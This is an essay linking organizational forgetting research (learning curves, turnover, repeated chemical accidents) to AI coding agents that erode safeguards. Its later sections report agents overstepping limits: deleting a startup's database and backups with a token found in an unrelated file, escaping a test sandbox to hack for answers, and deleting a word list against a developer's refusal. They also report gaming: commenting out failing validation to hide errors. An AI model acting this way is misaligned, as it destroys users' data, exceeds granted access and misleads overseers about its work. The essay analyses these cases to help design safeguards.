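# Organizational forgetting and AI agents that erode safeguards

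## How organizations remember, and how AI agents do

Organizational forgetting is the loss, accidental or intended, of knowledge that an organization once had. Management researchers have studied it since about 1980, mostly as the neglected counterpart of organizational learning and because lost know-how costs money. It also affects safety. Firms rely on routines, repeated ways of doing something that persist when the people who do them change. Some routines are safeguards, which exist to prevent or limit harm, such as checks, limits, approval steps and backups. Someone introduced each safeguard for a reason, its rationale. If the organization forgets the rationale but keeps the safeguard, whoever next looks for savings finds a step that takes time and has no visible benefit.

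AI agents now face the same situation. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can read files, run commands and change things as well as produce text. A persistent agent keeps working on the same system over many sessions, carrying notes or memory between them. It might maintain a company's billing software for months, or process its invoices. People and other agents built most of what it works on. Some of the checks it encounters have no written purpose, and others have one that is no longer in the text the agent is working from. The danger in both settings is erosion, the removal or weakening of safeguards through changes that each look reasonable.

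### Where an organization keeps what it knows

Theorists once disputed whether organizations can remember. Some considered organizational memory only a metaphor, while others raised the possibility that organizations are mental entities that can think. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) cites both positions. It adopts a definition from James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson's 1991 article that avoids the dispute by treating organizational memory as stored information from an organization's past that people can use in present decisions.

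Walsh and Ungson divided organizational memory among five "retention bins". Individuals remember what happened. Culture is how members have learned to perceive problems and feel about them. Transformations are the logic by which an organization turns inputs into outputs, which in practice means its procedures. Structure, the division into roles and units, reflects what the organization has learned about its environment, and "ecology" is the physical workplace. Documents have no separate bin, but Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, had already listed files, accounts and rule books as stores of memory, along with professional standards and the stories people tell at work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* adds a firm's products, which change as the firm learns from experience. On this broad view, a relief valve on a tank or a line in a program is also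 part of an organization's memory.

Turnover, the departure and replacement of an organization's members, empties the individual bin but leaves much of the other stores intact. Sune and Fernandez (2009), in *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education*, used 52 interviews to study 33 replacements of lecturers or course coordinators in one university department. By the interviewees' estimate, a new lecturer needed about four times the usual preparation in the first semester and at least three semesters to become expert. The burden was much lighter in courses whose coordinator had standardized the teaching and written the material down. In Fiedler and Welpe's survey of 122 respondents, mostly from consulting, financial, automotive and electrical firms, standardized procedures were associated with better organizational memory, and writing information down statistically accounted for the whole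 association. Both studies rely on people's reports about their own workplaces, and both concern knowledge of how to do the job. A newcomer can learn what to teach from a complete set of slides without learning why the course took that form.

### Why a routine can outlive its rationale

Levitt and March's account of learning explains the gap. They argue that organizations draw inferences from their history and encode them in routines, and that a routine makes "the lessons, but not the history" available to people who were not there. This is much of what makes routines valuable. A new cashier can count the till twice every evening without hearing about the theft that led to the rule, and the rule remains after everyone who remembers the theft has left.

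Organizations could also write the history down, but Levitt and March observe that much experience goes unrecorded simply because recording it would take too many resources. People may also fail to retrieve what they do record. They recall knowledge more easily when they have used it recently and often, or when it is close to their own responsibilities. When a safeguard is a daily check, staff stay familiar with the check but have no occasion to use the reason for it. A safeguard that works also removes reminders of that reason, because the harm it prevents stops happening. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, accordingly expects forgetting to be worst where a lesson must last a long time without active use. Lessons can be lost suddenly, for instance in a reorganization, or gradually, as people lose their understanding of where a lesson came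 from and what it meant.

An organization can therefore keep a routine after forgetting the reason for it, and Easterby-Smith and Lyles (2011), in *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting*, list the loss of routines and the loss of reasons separately. The trouble starts when forgetting the reason leads the organization to drop the routine. Baker (2011), in *Those who forget the past*, a magazine column, describes a year-long inquiry into an unnamed organization, about a century old, that had once managed advanced technology projects brilliantly. The investigators found a 1922 letter in its files from the chief executive, setting out lessons that perfectly fitted the organization's problems in 2011. The organization had learned these lessons several times and lost its bearings about every 20 years, roughly once per generation of leaders. Baker's explanation is that new leaders let their predecessors'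 processes lapse. Most of these processes, according to Baker, began as a reaction to a disaster that nobody now remembers, and nobody misses them until the next disaster. This is one consultant's reading of one client, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

Not every unexplained routine deserves protection. Levitt and March describe "superstitious learning", in which people feel sure they have learned something but are wrong about how their actions affected the outcome. A firm that succeeds whatever it does will credit its success to the routines it happened to start with. Easterby-Smith and Lyles argue that some forgetting helps loosen practices that once made sense but no longer fit the organization's goals. So a person who comes across an unexplained check cannot tell from the check alone whether it still prevents a disaster, guards against one that can no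 longer occur, or never did anything. Much of the disagreement about how to protect safeguards starts from this difficulty.

### Four kinds of forgetting

The best-known way of sorting these losses comes from the management researchers Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips. Their 2004 paper, *Remembrance of Things Past?*, drew on an exploratory study of several cases. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, an article for managers published in MIT Sloan Management Review the same year, sets out the scheme as a grid. One axis separates accidental from intended loss, and the other separates established knowledge from new knowledge.

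| | Established knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental loss** | Memory decay | Failure to capture |
| **Intended loss** | Unlearning | Avoiding bad habits |

An organization's memory can decay even when every document survives. Easterby-Smith and Lyles describe how the glassmaker Pilkington stored old records in boxes, each with a barcode that identified who had deposited it. Nobody kept a list of the contents. To find anything, a searcher had to know what the depositor had probably worked on, and the depositor might have left the company or died.

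Failure to capture happens earlier, before new knowledge has become established in the organization. Baker gives the example of a project that is closing down. The team members are looking for their next posts, and more urgent tasks take priority over collecting the project's lessons and passing them on. In *The dynamics of knowledge in international strategic alliances*, a thesis on hotels in Cuba, Martin de Holan (2000) calls this missing work "consolidation", the effort an organization must make to keep knowledge after acquiring it.

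Unlearning is the deliberate removal of something established. The *Handbook of Organizational Learning and Knowledge Management* describes how the staff of the Hotel Lutetia in Paris learned that the German army was about to requisition the building. They walled up the door to the wine cellar and hid or destroyed every copy of the wine list, believing that a forgotten cellar would survive the war. The case is unusual because the staff wanted to recover the wine, while a firm that unlearns usually wants to get rid of old knowledge that holds it back. *MIT Sloan Management Review* gives an example of avoiding bad habits, in which a business picks up poor practices from a partner and must deliberately discard them.

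Researchers use the term "forgetting" differently. Broekema counts only unintended loss as forgetting, and Sune and Fernandez likewise reserve "unlearning" for deliberate loss. A literature review, *Organizational forgetting Part I*, found the field fragmented, with work on unlearning separate from work on knowledge loss and on knowledge depreciation. Knowledge depreciation is the share of accumulated production experience that stops helping output in each period, and economists have measured it at widely differing rates. For safeguards, the wide definition, which covers both accidental and deliberate loss, is more useful because their removal usually involves both. The organization first loses the rationale by accident, and then, perhaps years later, somebody removes the routine on purpose, believing that this is healthy unlearning.

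### What a persistent agent carries from one session to the next

The model inside an AI agent usually does not change as the agent works. Continuity comes from the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and checks. The model and harness hold information in several places, and a rationale can be lost from any of them.

Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They hold much general knowledge, such as how payment systems tend to fail, but usually nothing about why a particular firm set a particular limit. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this gap. In its example, an agent must decide what to do with an invoice that does not match its purchase order. An operating procedure lets the agent accept price differences below 250 euros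 from preferred suppliers. A separate procurement policy sends every difference on medical equipment to compliance review, whatever the amount. An agent given only the operating procedure would accept a 200-euro difference on a medical device from a preferred supplier, and it would have followed its instructions correctly.

The agent works from its context window, the text that the model can process at one time. The window contains the instructions, the exchange so far, the files the agent has opened and the output of commands. The reason for a safeguard may be recorded in an old ticket, but it can't affect the agent's decision if that ticket isn't in the window.

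Long tasks fill the context window. Many harnesses respond with compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a shorter summary that the model itself usually writes. A summary written to finish the current task will favor details such as changed files and failing tests. An instruction like "keep this delay, because the processor's records lag" can lose its reason and become "keep this delay", or be dropped entirely. Researchers have begun to measure what compaction loses.

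Rule files offer some protection. A rule file is a text file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads as standing instructions, and the harness can reload it at the start of every session. But each line takes up room in the context window, which encourages people to write short commands that leave out the history behind them. Rule files also go stale, and text that no longer matches the system looks just like text that does. Kirchdorfer and colleagues add that when a firm gives each agent its own instructions, copies of the same rule begin to differ as people update some and miss others. They propose a shared memory in which every rule has a field for its purpose.

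The harness also saves notes during one session and searches them in a later one. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) describes how many such systems reduce a document to short facts, or to links between named things, before storing it. A memo that changes a refund limit becomes the name of the limit and a number. The reason, the conditions and the approval do not fit that form, so the system does not store them. Some systems also overwrite an older fact when a newer one contradicts it, so a proposal can replace an approved decision.

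Yehia and colleagues' own system, Mem++, keeps every document whole and selects among them only when someone asks a question. They tested it on 73 questions about a fictional organization with 443 documents spread over 18 months. With one of the two answering models, it had the best overall score, 57.6 out of 100. But on questions that required following a chain of justifications, no system scored above 22.7. Mem++ scored 21.5 on these, barely above Zep, which stores extracted facts instead of the documents and scored 20.7. Keeping the reasons was apparently not enough, because the system also had to find and connect them. The answering models were small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a current one might do much better.

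The last store is the system the agent edits. Its code, configuration, tests and change history outlast the session, and the agent reads them afresh each time. This is the agent's most durable memory, but often the one that records the fewest reasons, because a program runs equally well without an explanation of its instructions.

Each new session therefore partly resembles staff turnover, in which a skilled newcomer has only written records to work from. The comparison is imperfect because an agent can search ten years of change history in minutes, which few new employees would attempt. But it cannot find what nobody wrote down, and it cannot ask a more experienced colleague unless someone has arranged for it to do so.

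### An invented example: the five-second wait

In this invented example, an online shop's payment service sends each charge to an outside card processor. Sometimes the processor doesn't reply, so the service checks whether the charge went through and resends it if it finds no record. An earlier version checked immediately, but the processor's records ran a few seconds behind, so the service resent charges that had already gone through and some customers paid twice. An engineer fixed this by adding a five-second wait before the check, and later left the firm. No comment, ticket or rule file gives the reason for the wait, and the entry in the change history reads "adjust retry timing".

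Two years later a manager asks an agent to make the service faster. The agent measures the delays and finds that the slowest payments all include a five-second wait, which nothing in the code explains. It knows from its training that fixed waits are often left over from debugging, but also that hasty retries are a well-known cause of duplicate payments. A careful agent will check whether the wait prevents duplicates. It finds the lookup, which appears to prevent them already, and infers that the wait is redundant.

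The agent deletes the line and runs the tests. The tests use a simulated processor whose records update instantly, so the lookup finds the first charge even without the wait. Every test passes, and the run finishes sooner. The reviewer, who joined after the engineer left, sees one deleted line and a large gain in speed, and approves the change. Double charges return, but only when a reply is lost while the processor's records are behind, perhaps a few times a week among many thousands of payments. By the time the complaints add up, the agent has made forty other changes.

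A capable, careful model could make this mistake, and a newly hired engineer with the same files could reason the same way. If the firm had meanwhile moved to a processor with instant records, deleting the wait would have been right, but the agent would have seen the same code and test results. The agent could even have written the wait itself. If its notes from that session contain only "fixed duplicate charges, tests pass", it has little more to go on two years later than a stranger would.

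### Five views on protecting safeguards

People who want to prevent such losses disagree about where to intervene. The first view is that whoever adds a safeguard should record the reason with it, for example in a decision record, a short dated note of one decision, its reasons and the rejected alternatives. The second is that a safeguard should work even if no person or agent understands it, through a mechanical check, meaning a test or block that code runs on every change. The third is that anyone who wants to remove a safeguard must prove that removal is safe and get approval. Management of change, an industrial procedure, similarly requires a hazard review and approval before anyone alters equipment or procedures. The fourth is that records and tests cannot replace people who understand the system, so a firm must keep such people and keep them in practice. The fifth is that firms should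 test their safeguards regularly and retire those they no longer need, because having many unexplained checks makes the vital ones harder to recognize.

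## How fast firms forget, and how much turnover explains

The value of these protections depends partly on how quickly organizations lose what they know. Economists have measured this mainly in manufacturing, where firms record output and hours worked. Estimates range from possibly no loss to more than half of a firm's production know-how in a month, and they differ widely even for the same wartime shipyards.

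### The depreciation model

Measurements of forgetting grew out of the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less labor to build as the number already built went up. Engineers took from his figures the rule that each doubling of past output cuts the inputs needed per aircraft by 20 percent, according to *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard's study of Lockheed's airliner production. Under this rule, a firm's experience is the number of units it has ever built, so experience can only grow, and an aircraft finished ten years ago counts as much as one finished last month.

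Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in their 1990 study of shipbuilding. They let old experience lose value at a constant rate:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here K(t) is the firm's stock of production knowledge in month t, q(t − 1) is the previous month's output, and λ (lambda) is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. Knowledge depreciation is 1 − λ. If λ equals 1, the firm loses no knowledge and the formula reduces to the ordinary learning curve. The hours needed to produce one unit are A × K^(−b), where A and b are positive constants, so output per hour rises as K grows.

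Researchers can't observe K, so they look for the values of λ and b that best reproduce the record of output and hours. If they leave out something else that slowed the work, its effect can end up in the estimate of λ.

How much knowledge a firm keeps through a pause in production depends heavily on its monthly retention rate, and two published estimates of that rate differ widely. In a 1995 study of 36 pizza stores, Eric Darr, Argote and Epple found, as Sune and Fernandez report, that only 47.4% of the knowledge a store had at the start of a month was left at the end. At that rate, about 11% (0.474³) would remain after three months without production. Benkard found that 61% of an aircraft maker's experience survived a year, which is equivalent to about 96% a month, or about 88% after three months.

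The model also implies that experience levels off in a firm that never stops producing. If monthly output holds steady at q, the stock settles at q/(1 − λ), where each month's new experience just replaces what the firm loses. That is 25 months' worth of output for the aircraft maker and less than two for the pizza store, so a pizza store that had been open for twenty years would have barely more usable experience than one that opened six months ago.

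Forgetting adds a lot of labor when learning is strong. In Benkard's estimates, doubling the stock of experience cuts the labor per plane by 35 to 40 percent. A firm that built nothing for a year would keep 61 percent of its stock and need roughly 36 to 44 percent more hours for its next plane than if it had forgotten nothing.

### Aircraft, shipyards and a disputed number

Forgetting is hard to detect when production is steady. Benkard points out that a 20 percent learning rate with no forgetting and a 25 percent rate with some forgetting might fit the records of a steady military program equally well. Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar was a better test because the airliner market of the 1970s was unstable. Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984, with as few as 4 in one year and as many as 42 in another.

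The hours per plane fell as expected until the 112th plane, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that, they rose. The ordinary learning curve described the first 112 planes well but did not fit the full series. Benkard tested other explanations, including a 1977 strike, the cost of changing the production rate, and the strain of building two versions of the plane at once. None explained the pattern as well as forgetting did. Letting λ fall below 1 reduced the model's squared error from 12.9 to 2.9.

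Benkard attributes much of the loss to a union contract. Senior workers had "bumping rights", which let them take junior colleagues' jobs during layoffs, and the company had to fill openings from within where it could. Filling one opening could move as many as ten people into different work. The explanation is plausible, but Benkard could not test it because Lockheed's data did not record who worked on which plane. If this explanation is right, the word "forgetting" is a little misleading, as Benkard concedes, since "it may be that no individual is forgetting anything".

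In the older and more famous case, American shipyards built large numbers of Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War, and their productivity rose dramatically. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that the yards' knowledge also decayed fast. The essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* puts their estimate at 15 to 25 percent lost per month, quoting a summary by César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge. At those rates, a yard that stopped for a year would have kept between 3 and 14 percent of what it knew.

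Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from primary records in the U.S. National Archives. The records were detailed enough for Thompson to account for changes in what the yards were building and to try other forms of the learning curve. Thompson found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier work had, and concluded that they "may well be zero". Hidalgo's summary gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 percent a month.

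In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) had already added new figures for the yards' investment in physical capital and found that the estimated rate of learning was sensitive to them. Some of the apparent improvement in workers' and managers' skill was due to better equipment. Researchers could presumably mistake other changes for forgetting in the same way.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, use data from inside a firm to argue that earlier studies left out features of production and labor relations, and that this omission can produce large but spurious rates of forgetting. They find that simpler explanations do at least as well. Benkard's study contains an example. Late in the program, Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar, and only about 70 percent of the production tasks carried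 over. A model that ignored this difference exaggerated the forgetting because it counted unfamiliar work as lost knowledge. Benkard corrected for the difference and still found substantial forgetting. Kleiner and colleagues do not deny that forgetting happens, but they think it matters less to productivity than the earlier literature suggested.

The table converts the estimates to a common scale, assuming in each case that production has stopped.

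| Setting | Kept per month | Left after 3 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza stores, 1995 estimate | 47.4% | 11% | about 0.01% |
| Shipyards, 1990 estimate | 75–85% | 42–61% | 3–14% |
| Shipyards, Thompson's estimate | 94–97%, possibly 100% | 83–91% | 48–69% |
| Aircraft, Benkard's estimate | 96% | 88% | 61% |

The last figure for pizza can't be taken literally, since a store that closed for a year would not lose 99.99% of its ability to make pizza. The researchers fitted λ to fluctuations at stores that were open, so their data don't show what happens after a long closure. For the shipyards, Thompson's estimate is more credible because it uses fuller records and more controls. The two more careful manufacturing estimates are therefore fairly close, at a few percent a month or less, though the objection from Kleiner and colleagues still applies to the higher end.

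### Rusty skills and departing people

A firm can lose production knowledge because its people get out of practice or because they leave. Refresher training helps with lack of practice, and better pay or safer working conditions may help reduce departures.

Individuals do get out of practice. In Bailey's *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989), paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical apparatus, then repeated the task up to 114 days later. Among the 31 people with usable results, how much they had learned and how long they had been away together explained 71 percent of the variation in how much slower they had become.

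Earlier evidence on turnover was mixed. In the studies that Sune and Fernandez review, sports teams with more new players performed worse that season. High turnover also hurt a temporary employment agency's offices, where staff had to learn each client's preferences, while low turnover did no harm and may have helped. But Argote and colleagues found no effect of hiring and departures on the shipyards' productivity, and suspected that the yards' structure had protected them. The pizza study could not establish an effect of turnover either.

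David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, show why data on whole firms could not settle how much forgetting turnover explains. The standard model applies a single retention rate, λ, to all the experience a firm has accumulated. It therefore treats the experience of someone who left five years ago as being as useful as that of someone still at work, and a newcomer's first month as equal to a veteran's latest. David and Brachet use three parameters instead. People who stay keep a share λ of their past experience from one period to the next. The firm keeps a share γ of the experience of people who have left. Newcomers' current experience counts μ times as much as that of established staff.

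If μ is 1, skill decay accounts for (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) of the total loss, and turnover for (λ − γ)/(1 − γ). Suppose, for illustration, that people who stay keep 94% of their experience and the firm keeps 82% of what leavers knew. Of the 18 points lost, 6 would have been lost anyway through lack of practice, and the departure caused the other 12.

To estimate these quantities, David and Brachet needed records that tied performance to individuals, so they used all trauma-related ambulance runs in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005. Ambulance runs also suit this purpose because dispatchers send whichever crew is close and free, which leaves a company little scope to hide the weakness of new staff by giving them easy cases. Turnover and skill decay both contributed to forgetting, and turnover contributed twice as much.

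This is the best available evidence that turnover drives forgetting, though the two-to-one ratio may not hold elsewhere. Ambulance companies have trouble keeping paramedics, and David and Brachet's formula implies that skill decay matters less where people leave quickly, because they have had less time to build up experience that could fade. Where staff stay for decades, skill decay from lack of practice could matter more than turnover.

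In *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, López and Suñé studied a line where workers cut salted codfish with mechanical saws. They suspected that earlier studies had missed the effect of turnover because observations were too far apart to catch a temporary dip in productivity, so they recorded who worked each of 225 shifts and how many shifts each person had already done. The company kept about three permanent workers on the line for the first months, expanded the crew to between six and ten with temporary and transferred staff when demand peaked, and then shrank it again. The equipment, layout and supervisors stayed essentially the same.

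Productivity fell after the influx of inexperienced workers, even though the line's cumulative output kept growing. The ordinary learning curve cannot explain this drop. In the fuller study that López and Suñé published in 2013, the losses came in episodes after abrupt turnover, with little loss in between, rather than at the steady rate that a constant λ implies.

López and Suñé measure the firm's knowledge by the average experience of the people on the line. Hiring a novice lowers the average, which they count as forgetting even if everyone who knew the work is still there, and dismissing the novice raises it again, which they count as learning. This is a reasonable way to predict how much fish the line will cut, but it would be a poor way to track whether an organization still knows why it has a rule, because hiring someone who doesn't know the reason doesn't make anyone else forget it.

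### What output per hour leaves out

These studies measured how well firms or crews performed, and mostly how fast they worked. None observed whether anyone still knew the reason for a safeguard. Speed also doesn't reliably indicate safety, because work can slow down while safety is unaffected, or speed up as safety gets worse.

The codfish line is an example of the first. López and Suñé explain that new workers were slow partly because they were afraid of the saw blade, so some of the productivity the firm lost during its hiring peaks was due to workers being careful.

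The shipyards are a more serious example of the second. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997), the working-paper version of the 2001 study, examined Calship, one of the largest yards in the program. Output per worker there rose impressively, as a learning curve would predict, but the rise was strongly associated with more capital per worker and with falling quality, measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the crew.

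The same thing can happen when a firm drops a useful check. Output per hour is higher until the harm appears, and an economist fitting the standard model to the firm's records would count the gain as learning.

Production skill also differs from the rationale for a safeguard in how it is lost. People acquire production skill a little with every unit they make, so it makes sense to think of it as shrinking by some percentage. The reason for a safeguard is often a single fact that a few people learned on one occasion. The organization keeps that fact as long as someone there can supply it and then loses it entirely, rather than losing 4% of it each month.

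Suppose three people know why a check exists, each has a 15% chance of leaving each year, and none of them passes the reason on or writes it down. The chance that all three have gone after t years is (1 − 0.85^t)^3, which is about 17% after five years and 52% after ten. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the loss can go unnoticed for years until one resignation completes it. A reorganization that moves all three people at once has the same effect immediately. Adding a fourth person who knows the reason lowers the ten-year figure to 42%, and a note that people can find and understand could make the departures matter much less.

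The key quantity in David and Brachet's terms is γ, the share of leavers' knowledge that the firm keeps. It can differ between a routine and its rationale, since a firm may keep nearly all of the routine and none of the reason for it. Structure can help preserve routines. In *When does employee turnover matter?*, Hong (2025) found that standardized tasks softened the effects of turnover on computer projects at U.S. federal agencies. No study described here has estimated γ separately for reasons.

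### Accidents that happened twice

The closest evidence on how firms forget why their safeguards exist is less precise. Much of it comes from the chemical industry, particularly from Trevor Kletz, a former safety adviser at the British company ICI. New Scientist's *Safety and the short-term memory* (1993), a review of Kletz's book *Lessons from Disaster*, reports four serious accidents in the British chemical industry that happened again in the same company ten or more years later. Kletz's explanation was that "only people have memories and they move on", and it led him to a rule against changing equipment or procedures without knowing why they were introduced.

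The gap of ten years or more fits this explanation well, because it is long enough for most of the people who dealt with the first accident to have changed jobs or retired. But the second accident sometimes happened in a different part of the company, where people may never have learned the lesson from the first. Failing to tell one plant what happened at another is a different problem from a plant losing its own history, and it needs a different remedy.

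These four cases also cannot show how often this happens, because Kletz chose cases in which the accident recurred. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many serious accidents the same companies had in total, and how many of the resulting precautions were still in place and understood decades later. The cases are good evidence, though, that a large, technically competent firm can learn from a serious accident and still repeat it.

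The same review describes the 1987 fire that killed 31 people at King's Cross, a London Underground station. It began when a lighted match fell into grease and dust beneath an escalator. There had been about 20 escalator fires a year since 1958, which staff called "smoulderings". None had killed anyone, and people came to believe that none could become serious. Staff began calling the fire brigade only when a fire looked likely to get out of control.

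The reviewer presents King's Cross as a failure of corporate memory, but it is only loosely a case of lost rationale. The Underground had a fresh reminder of the danger every few weeks. It had also never carried out some recommendations from earlier fires, so in those cases there was no safeguard whose purpose people could forget. Because harmless incidents were so frequent, the staff seem to have stopped recognizing that small fires and fatal ones start in the same way. Better archives alone would probably not have corrected this.

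### Reorganizations and cuts

If firms lose knowledge in episodes, reorganizations and staff cuts are the obvious times to look for losses. *Stories to keep us safe* (Macleod, 2020) retells three accidents that an organizational change helped cause, all from the archive of a British process-safety journal.

In 1992, a fire burst from a vessel during cleaning at Hickson and Welsh, a British chemical manufacturer, and killed five people. The company had reorganized its management and abolished the post of plant manager. An area manager was supposed to take over the plant manager's responsibilities, but was overloaded and gave too little attention to planning the cleaning.

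In 1998, a pipe made brittle by cold failed at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, and the explosion and fire killed two people. Esso had moved its engineers off the site. They still answered specific questions from the plant, but engineers and operators had less casual conversation. People have to know that something is doubtful before they can ask about it, and casual conversation is one way they find out.

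In 2008, a runaway reaction during a plant start-up at Bayer CropScience killed two people. The company had cut its technical advisers without making sure it kept the necessary knowledge of hazards. The person who advised on operations for the rebuilding project had no relevant experience of running that plant, and the new design did not match the existing one.

Only the Bayer case clearly involves knowledge that had left the organization. At Longford the knowledge had moved out of easy reach, and at Hickson and Welsh the main shortage was of attention. All three accounts come from people working backward from a disaster, who can easily find a reorganization and give it a prominent role. These case histories leave out the many companies that restructured in those years without an explosion, so they cannot show whether restructuring raises the risk, or by how much.

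### How long lessons last

Two studies have followed companies across an industry after serious errors, which avoids some of the problems with hand-picked cases. Peter Madsen's 2009 study of American coal mining found that companies learned from disasters, including those at other companies. In a 2015 study of drug companies, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler described how a company's attention turns toward safety after a serious error, then moves back to other goals over time.

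This evidence is stronger than a list of repeated accidents because it includes firms regardless of what happened to them later, and it is closer to the subject than hours per ship. But a drift away from safety does not show that anyone has forgotten the reason for a precaution. Managers can remember an accident and still decide, after eight quiet years, that the precautions cost too much. From outside, they look the same as managers who had never heard of the accident, but a written record will help them much less.

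Research on government comes closer to examining how reasons disappear. Political scientists call a persistent inability to retain lessons "institutional amnesia". Broekema draws on Alastair Stark, who connects it to how quickly officials move between posts. Stark also sees shared stories as a way to preserve how and why a lesson was learned after the people involved have left. Broekema also cites Christopher Pollitt's observation that officials who have just been reorganized concentrate on their new assignments and seldom look at existing records, so even complete files may go unread.

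Broekema predicts that an organization is least likely to forget a lesson when the same unit learns, stores and applies it. The risk should rise with each handover and be highest when the lesson comes from an outside body, such as a public inquiry, because the organization must first take in a conclusion that its own people did not reach.

Many safety rules begin this way, as an investigator's report that passes through a head office before it reaches the people who must follow it. If the prediction is right, some of the safeguards that were hardest to acquire are also among the easiest to stop understanding. Broekema offers it as a theoretical expectation and calls for tests that follow particular lessons over long periods in many organizations.

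## What AI agents do to systems they do not fully understand

Researchers can give an AI agent the same task on two versions of a program, repeat the run with other models, and read every command afterward. A chemical plant can't be run both with and without a reorganization for comparison. Agents haven't maintained software long enough to repeat a mistake after ten years, so there is no equivalent yet of the recurring accidents Kletz described. But several experiments from 2026 examine steps by which a safeguard could disappear.

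### Four kinds of damage

News coverage often lumps together four different kinds of harm by agents. In sudden destruction, an agent wipes out data or a working system in one step. In erosion, it weakens safeguards gradually, through changes that each look reasonable. In a rewrite, it builds a new system to replace an old one and leaves out some of the old system's safeguards. In a deliberate bypass, it gets around a known restriction, where "known" means only that the restriction was in the text the agent was working from or that the agent mentioned it in its written reasoning.

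| Kind of damage | What the agent lacked | Forgetting? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden destruction | Usually a limit on what it could do | No |
| Erosion | The reason for the safeguard | Yes |
| Loss in a rewrite | The reason, or any sign that the safeguard existed | Yes |
| Deliberate bypass | Compliance, not information | No |

Accidental removal and deliberate bypass need different remedies. A note explaining a check might stop an agent from deleting it as clutter, but it would do little to stop an agent that has read a restriction and is working around it. Deliberate bypass drew much of the attention in 2026. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several cases from that summer, including two OpenAI models that escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company to get the answers to a test.

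On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. It used a single command and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. To carry out the deletion, it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web domains. He says in a post quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* that nobody at the company knew it could also delete storage. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Crane put more weight on weaknesses like these than on the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

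The hosting provider, Railway, gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but a deletion that a program requested through Railway's API, the interface for software, took effect immediately. The agent used the API, so it deleted PocketOS's database without having to remove a safeguard. Railway's engineers may have forgotten the delay when they built the API, or decided that programs didn't need it. Railway has since added the delay to the API, and PocketOS got its data back, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

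### Agents that switch off a failing check

Less dramatic cases appear in developers' complaints about their tools. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding products and models. They filtered the reports with three language models, read the remaining candidates by hand, and confirmed 547 failures that occurred during ordinary work, without any attacker. Agents violated an explicit instruction in 221 cases, destroyed something in 134 and got past an access control in 100, with some reports counted in more than one category. Most of the 547 failures were not cases of forgetting.

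Thirteen reports described what Al Hasan and Biswas call "evasive repair", in which an agent hides an error instead of fixing it. In one of them, a developer asked an agent to fix mismatched data types. The agent commented out the failing validation logic, so the code stayed in the file but no longer ran, and added notes to finish the job later. It later described this as "taking shortcuts".

This differs from the invented case of the five-second wait, in which the agent looked for the purpose of the delay and drew the wrong conclusion. Here the agent disabled the validation logic because that was the quickest way to make the error go away. Lost rationale didn't cause the change, since validation logic is recognizable as a check even to a reader who doesn't know which bad data it was meant to stop. But future maintainers could lose the rationale as a result. Whoever opens the file next will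 find inactive code with no explanation of what it protected, and may well delete it as a leftover.

In another report, a developer was building a filter to block offensive usernames, which required a list of offensive words. The agent treated the list as offensive content and deleted it, even though the developer had just refused permission. Misunderstanding the purpose of a safeguard resembles forgetting, but the agent also overrode a refusal. A comment explaining the list might have prevented the misunderstanding, but it would not have made the agent respect the refusal.

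A third agent relied on a CLAUDE.md file that was eight days out of date and concluded that a login system was broken. It proposed deleting working code to build something that already existed. The danger came from the firm's own written records, and reading the live code would have shown that the file was wrong.

These reports show that such failures happen, but Al Hasan and Biswas say they cannot be used to estimate failure rates, because the collection contains only failures. It also overrepresents severe failures that somebody noticed. That bias is probably worst for the erosion of safeguards, because people notice a deleted database within minutes, but a deleted check causes no trouble until the situation it guarded against comes up again. By then, the user may report the new harm without connecting it to an old edit.

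### Clearing out code that something still needs

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) makes the fullest argument that AI agents may erode safeguards, but it does not measure the erosion. It introduces the term "agentic entropy" for a gradual drift in which an agent's changes each work locally but together move a system away from its intended design. It argues in part that ugly old code, such as a delay loop or a seemingly redundant check, may handle an undocumented quirk or a rare timing fault. Agents are good at tidying such code, but the tidied version may pass its tests and then fail in production.

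As agents change more of a system, developers may understand less of it. Reviewers who understand less may let more bad changes through, and these make the system still harder to understand. If this loop exists, damage would accumulate at an increasing rate rather than a steady one.

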